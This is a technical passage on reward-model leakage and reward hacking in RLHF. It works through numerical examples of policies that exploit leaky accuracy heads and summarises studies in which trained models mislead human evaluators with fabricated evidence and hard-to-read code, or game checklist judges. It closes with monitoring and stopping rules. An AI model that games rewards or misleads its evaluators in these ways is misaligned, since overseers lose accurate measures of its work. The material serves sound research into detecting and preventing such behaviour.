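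The developer should set aside about a third of the pairs before correcting the model, splitting them by prompt so that edits of the same answer never appear in both the training and held-out sets. Some of the held-out edits should come from people or from a language model other than the one that wrote the training edits. Otherwise, a head that does well on the held-out pairs may only have learned to ignore one model's way of rewriting.

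Scoring the same held-out pairs before and after the correction makes the change easier to detect. If the leak in the earlier example falls from 0.25 to 0.03, with an interval of ±0.10, the largest plausible leak is 0.13. That is about a sixth of the head's response to accuracy if that response is still 0.75, which is within the suggested limit of a quarter. But if the response to accuracy has also fallen, to 0.40, the leak could be about a third of it, and the correction has not clearly passed. The rest of the matrix needs checking too, since removing fluency from the accuracy score may make that score respond more to length or formatting.

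A final set of pairs should test whether the leakage correction also removes deserved credit. In each pair, the better answer is longer because it adds a missing step or a necessary qualification. The accuracy score should rise about as much as it does for an equally important factual fix that leaves the length unchanged. If it rises much less, the leakage correction is too strong, and the developer should reduce λ or α and score the pairs again.

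## What leakage does to a policy trained on the scores

A reward model may still leak a little after correction. When the model only ranks finished answers, a small leak changes the order mainly when two answers are close in accuracy. Training a policy on the scores gives the leak more influence, because the policy can change its answers in whatever way raises the reward most easily.

### How a small leak changes the policy

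Take the accuracy head fitted to labels from raters swayed by good prose, whose score is 0.8 × accuracy + 0.3 × fluency. The developer pairs it with a clean fluency head and gives each a weight of ½. With a for accuracy and f for fluency, the total reward is

clean accuracy head: ½a + ½f

leaky accuracy head: ½(0.8a + 0.3f) + ½f = 0.4a + 0.65f

Suppose that raising fluency from zero to f takes ½f² of effort and raising accuracy from zero to a takes 2a², where effort measures how hard it is for training to produce the change. Accuracy takes four times as much effort as fluency for the same gain, since rewording an answer is usually easier than getting its facts right.

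Training maximises the reward minus the cost, so it improves each quality until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The cost of a little more is f per unit for fluency and 4a per unit for accuracy. Setting these equal to the weights in the total reward gives

clean: f = 0.5, and 4a = 0.5, so a = 0.125

leaky: f = 0.65, and 4a = 0.4, so a = 0.10

| | Clean accuracy head | Leaky accuracy head |
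|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| True accuracy | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy score | 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.275 |
| Total reward | 0.3125 | 0.4625 |

The leak makes the policy a fifth less accurate but more than doubles its score from the accuracy head. About 71% of that score comes from fluency. A dashboard of head scores would show accuracy, fluency and the total all rising from zero, so the developer wouldn't see the loss of accuracy.

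The accuracy score can also rise while true accuracy falls. If the developer trains the policy with the clean head and then switches to the leaky one, the policy's accuracy score is 0.25 at the switch. Further training with the leaky head raises the score to 0.275 while true accuracy drops from 0.125 to 0.10.

The head's 0.94 correlation with true accuracy offers little protection, because it was measured on a fixed dataset and training moves the policy towards different answers. The score is least informative where accuracy is hardest to improve. If reaching accuracy a took 10a² units of effort instead of 2a², the policy would reach an accuracy of only 0.02 and still score 0.211, with 92% of the score coming from fluency.

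Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts, where workers shift their effort towards whatever the employer measures most easily. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this work to AI systems. Their distortion index divides the weight that effectively guides the policy by the weight the developer intended. If the policy follows only the reward, the index in this example is 0.8 for accuracy and 1.3 for fluency. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before deployment by differentiating the reward model, which is difficult for text because accuracy and fluency are not inputs to the network. A leakage matrix can supply the same information. Their model assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve another. If checking the facts also makes an answer clearer, a leak may do less harm.

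An experiment on medical advice supports the idea that small edits to answers can reveal what a policy will learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies a reward that adds up the checklist criteria an LLM judge marks as met. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

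Training then raised the checklist score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers were four times as long, and some buried urgent advice under material the user hadn't asked for.

### Leakage, bad weights and missing attributes

A policy is reward hacking when it earns more reward without doing what the developer wanted. Leakage is only one cause, and the other causes need different remedies.

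Badly chosen weights can produce the same policy as a leak. In the example above, clean heads with weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.65 for fluency would also lead to an accuracy of 0.10. But the clean accuracy score would be 0.10, so the developer could see the problem, whereas the leaky score is 0.275.

A developer who knows the size of the leak can offset it by giving the leaky accuracy head a weight of 0.625 and the fluency head 0.3125:

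0.625 × (0.8a + 0.3f) + 0.3125f = 0.5a + 0.5f

This restores the intended policy but does not correct the accuracy score, which is 0.25 when true accuracy is 0.125. The developer still needs another way to measure accuracy.

A policy can also exploit a reward that leaves out a quality. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained to make accurate claims won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, partly because it added facts that were less relevant to the question. The extra facts were true, so the rise in the factuality score was accurate. Rewarding detail as well lowered the win rate to 36.9%, even though the share of correct claims rose. Combining the factuality reward with one for relevance instead gave a win rate of 54.4%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) takes a similar approach with checklists, combining the share of criteria met with the share of an answer's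 content that is both necessary and correct.

The way a developer adds up the scores can also make the policy worse. In the medical experiment, changing the criteria's weights left the score on the doctors' criteria at 25.3. Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group raised it to 36.8. That was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, because the policy could make up for failing one group by earning credit in another.

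Comparing the accuracy score with verified accuracy, and then scoring some edited answers, helps to tell these faults apart:

| Fault | Accuracy score during training | Verified accuracy | Effect of a fluency edit on the accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency leaks into accuracy | Can rise | Can fall | Raises it |
| Accuracy has too little weight | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | None |
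| The reward omits relevance | Can rise | Can rise | None |

Several of these faults can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

### How combining rewards loses information

Even when the heads don't leak, the training algorithm can erase differences between scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

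*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. When the rewards are added together before being normalised, an answer that earns neither reward has an advantage of −0.71 and the other has 0.71, whether the other earns one reward or both. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. The GDPO method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns both rewards, and that answer is reinforced more strongly. A final rescaling across the training batch keeps the overall size of the advantages stable.

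The GDPO paper compares GDPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, a small DeepSeek model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. The original model's accuracy was 29.8% on AIME, a set of competition problems. After training, it was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. GDPO cut the share of answers over the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

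Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger DeepSeek model's answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A developer could give credit for fluency only when an answer is accurate. This check should use verified accuracy where possible, because a leaky accuracy head would rate some fluent wrong answers as accurate.

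These experiments used rewards calculated by programs, so they don't show how GDPO behaves when heads leak. A simple calculation suggests that GDPO could make a leak worse. Suppose two equally accurate answers have fluencies of 1 and 2. The leaky accuracy head scores them 0.3 apart.

| Accuracy head | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO, before the batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
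| Leaky | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GDPO divides the 0.3-point gap by its own standard deviation, so the leak counts as much as the real difference in fluency. The batch rescaling doesn't undo this, because it treats every group alike. The problem is worst when a group's answers differ little in accuracy, which is likely if the policy always gets a question right or always gets it wrong.

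*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separate normalisation to stop the reward with the widest spread from dominating. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. In a translation experiment, GRPO raised a Llama model's Japanese readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its translation accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Separate normalisation gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

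Their formula also shows how a leak between two heads can weaken a third. If three heads are uncorrelated, each correlates at 0.58 with the advantage after separate normalisation. If leakage makes the accuracy and fluency heads correlate at 0.8, their correlations with the advantage rise to 0.84, while that of an independent safety head falls to 0.47. Training would then respond less to safety, even though the safety head doesn't leak.

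### Attractive faces, from raters to generated images

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) trace one bias from human raters to the output of image generators. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. One group ranked them by image fidelity or quality, and the other by aesthetic preference. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs.

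To limit differences in image quality, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the face they found more attractive a higher rank for both quality (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). Only the quality result suggests a halo effect, because attractiveness is a reasonable basis for an aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

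The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a chess system that scores competitors by their wins and losses. When they matched more attractive AI-generated faces against less attractive real ones, the AI-generated faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning roughly two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure the distortion in any existing one.

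Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to change 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs, which produced 16,000 images. Five reward models trained on human preferences scored every image with the same caption, "a photo of a face". In four of the models, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. The instructions given to ImageReward's annotators emphasised fidelity and match to the prompt, which may explain the weaker bias. Two comparison models without preference training did not show the same pattern.

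These edits resemble one row of a leakage matrix, but they are weaker evidence because they may also have changed other qualities. In PickScore, one of the five models, youth correlated with the score almost as strongly as attractiveness did. The bias also appeared in two sets of real photographs, where scores from HPSv3, another of the five, correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels.

The study shows how attractiveness affects overall preference. It doesn't measure leakage between named heads, because most of these models give a single score. An image-quality head trained on rankings like those from the quality group could learn the same bias.

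The bias also affected what image generators produced. The researchers trained one generator on scores from HPSv2.1 and another on those from PickScore. Over three rounds of training, predicted attractiveness rose in both generators' images, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female.

In a separate test, the researchers left the generators unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which each image starts, to raise the image's HPSv2.1 score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". For the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose too, although that model is also supposed to reward images that match the prompt. Predicted attractiveness rose less for another generator, SDXL-Turbo, from 0.49 to 0.69. In a smaller test with 300 PixArt-α images, 61 faces changed from male to female, according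 to a classifier, and only three changed the other way.

Asking raters about fidelity instead of aesthetics reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Mannering and colleagues also adjusted the scores by subtracting a multiple of predicted attractiveness. They chose the multiple to make the scores depend as little as possible on attractiveness while staying close to their original values. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

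Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, this adjustment can remove deserved credit. If a generator's distorted faces are both unattractive and badly drawn, an unbiased quality score should still correlate with attractiveness. The researchers did not train a generator on the adjusted scores, so we don't know whether the adjustment would stop its faces from changing.

### Wrong answers that convince people

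The clearest human evidence for language comes from an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

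Training made evaluators more likely to approve the output but barely improved its correctness. To see whether wrong outputs had become more convincing, the researchers compared cases where the model was wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
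| Questions, reward based on human judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply making less effort. The trained question-answering model made its wrong answers more convincing with consistent arguments and plausible fabricated evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

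The question-answering results resemble leakage from persuasiveness into accuracy, although the rewards were single scores. The programming reward had a simpler fault. It relied on two easy tests, which are not enough to show that a program works. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the problem.

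*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between satisfaction and truthfulness. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but on a test of marketplace advice the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric. In both studies, a developer who relied on approval would have concluded that training had worked.

### Monitoring accuracy during training

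The most important safeguard is a measure of accuracy that is not used in training. A developer can set aside prompts with verified answers, or give reviewers sources and enough time to check each claim. Quick spot checks are risky because the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment became worse at spotting errors as training progressed. Probes are not a substitute either, since in the same study a probing method that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did little better than chance on the trained model's errors.

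The more prompts the developer tests, the smaller the decline they can detect. If about 70% of answers are correct, the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate samples of 500 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts each, the margin falls to about ±3. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually narrows it further.

Checks also need to start early. When the medical experiment's researchers retrained and tracked their models, the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike the training prompts. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers, and the researchers track how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the stronger judge disagrees.

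*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the credit a training judge gives for newly satisfied criteria is unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Rejected credit is evidence that the training judge made an error, but matched pairs are needed to determine whether another attribute caused it.

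A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete reward. In the medical run with the better training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Developers should therefore include some comparisons with the original policy that don't use the training criteria.

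If the reward model is frozen during policy training, rescoring the same held-out counterfactual pairs will only give the same result. The developer should instead make new pairs at each checkpoint by editing some of the policy's latest answers. This tests whether leakage has grown as the policy's answers have moved away from those used to train the heads.

The original pairs can still test the policy itself. At each checkpoint, the developer can compare how likely the policy is to produce an accurate but plain answer and a fluent but false one of similar length. If the false answer becomes more likely relative to the accurate one, the policy may have learned to exploit the leak. Researchers have not yet tested this check on a leaky multi-head model.

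A leakage matrix can also help interpret a rising score. In the switch from the clean to the leaky head, fluency rose by 0.15, which should have added 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 to the accuracy score, but the score rose by only 0.025. The missing 0.02 implies that true accuracy fell by 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025, which it did. With real data, this calculation would be much less precise, but it could give the developer reason to run a larger fact check.

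Watching each head separately is useful but not sufficient. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some component scores consistently fell while the total rose. A falling accuracy score is a clear warning, but if other attributes leak into that score, it may never fall even when accuracy does.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers become when the checklist is removed. As the policy learns to meet the checklist unprompted, this gap should shrink. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judges, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop. But the gap can't reveal faults that the checklist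 omits, so it should only supplement fact checks.

No study has established when to stop training a policy because of leakage. The following limits are judgment calls:

| What to measure at each checkpoint | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score and verified accuracy on the same answers | The score rises, but verified accuracy falls by more than its margin of error |
| New pairs made from the policy's latest answers | A point of fluency moves the accuracy score over a quarter as much as a point of accuracy |
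| Newly earned credit, checked by independent judges | The share they reject rises at three checkpoints in a row |
| Blind comparisons with the starting policy, without the training criteria | Judges clearly prefer the starting policy |

After stopping, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before verified accuracy fell and repair the reward before resuming training. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is a poor alternative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a stronger penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when the policy had almost stopped learning.
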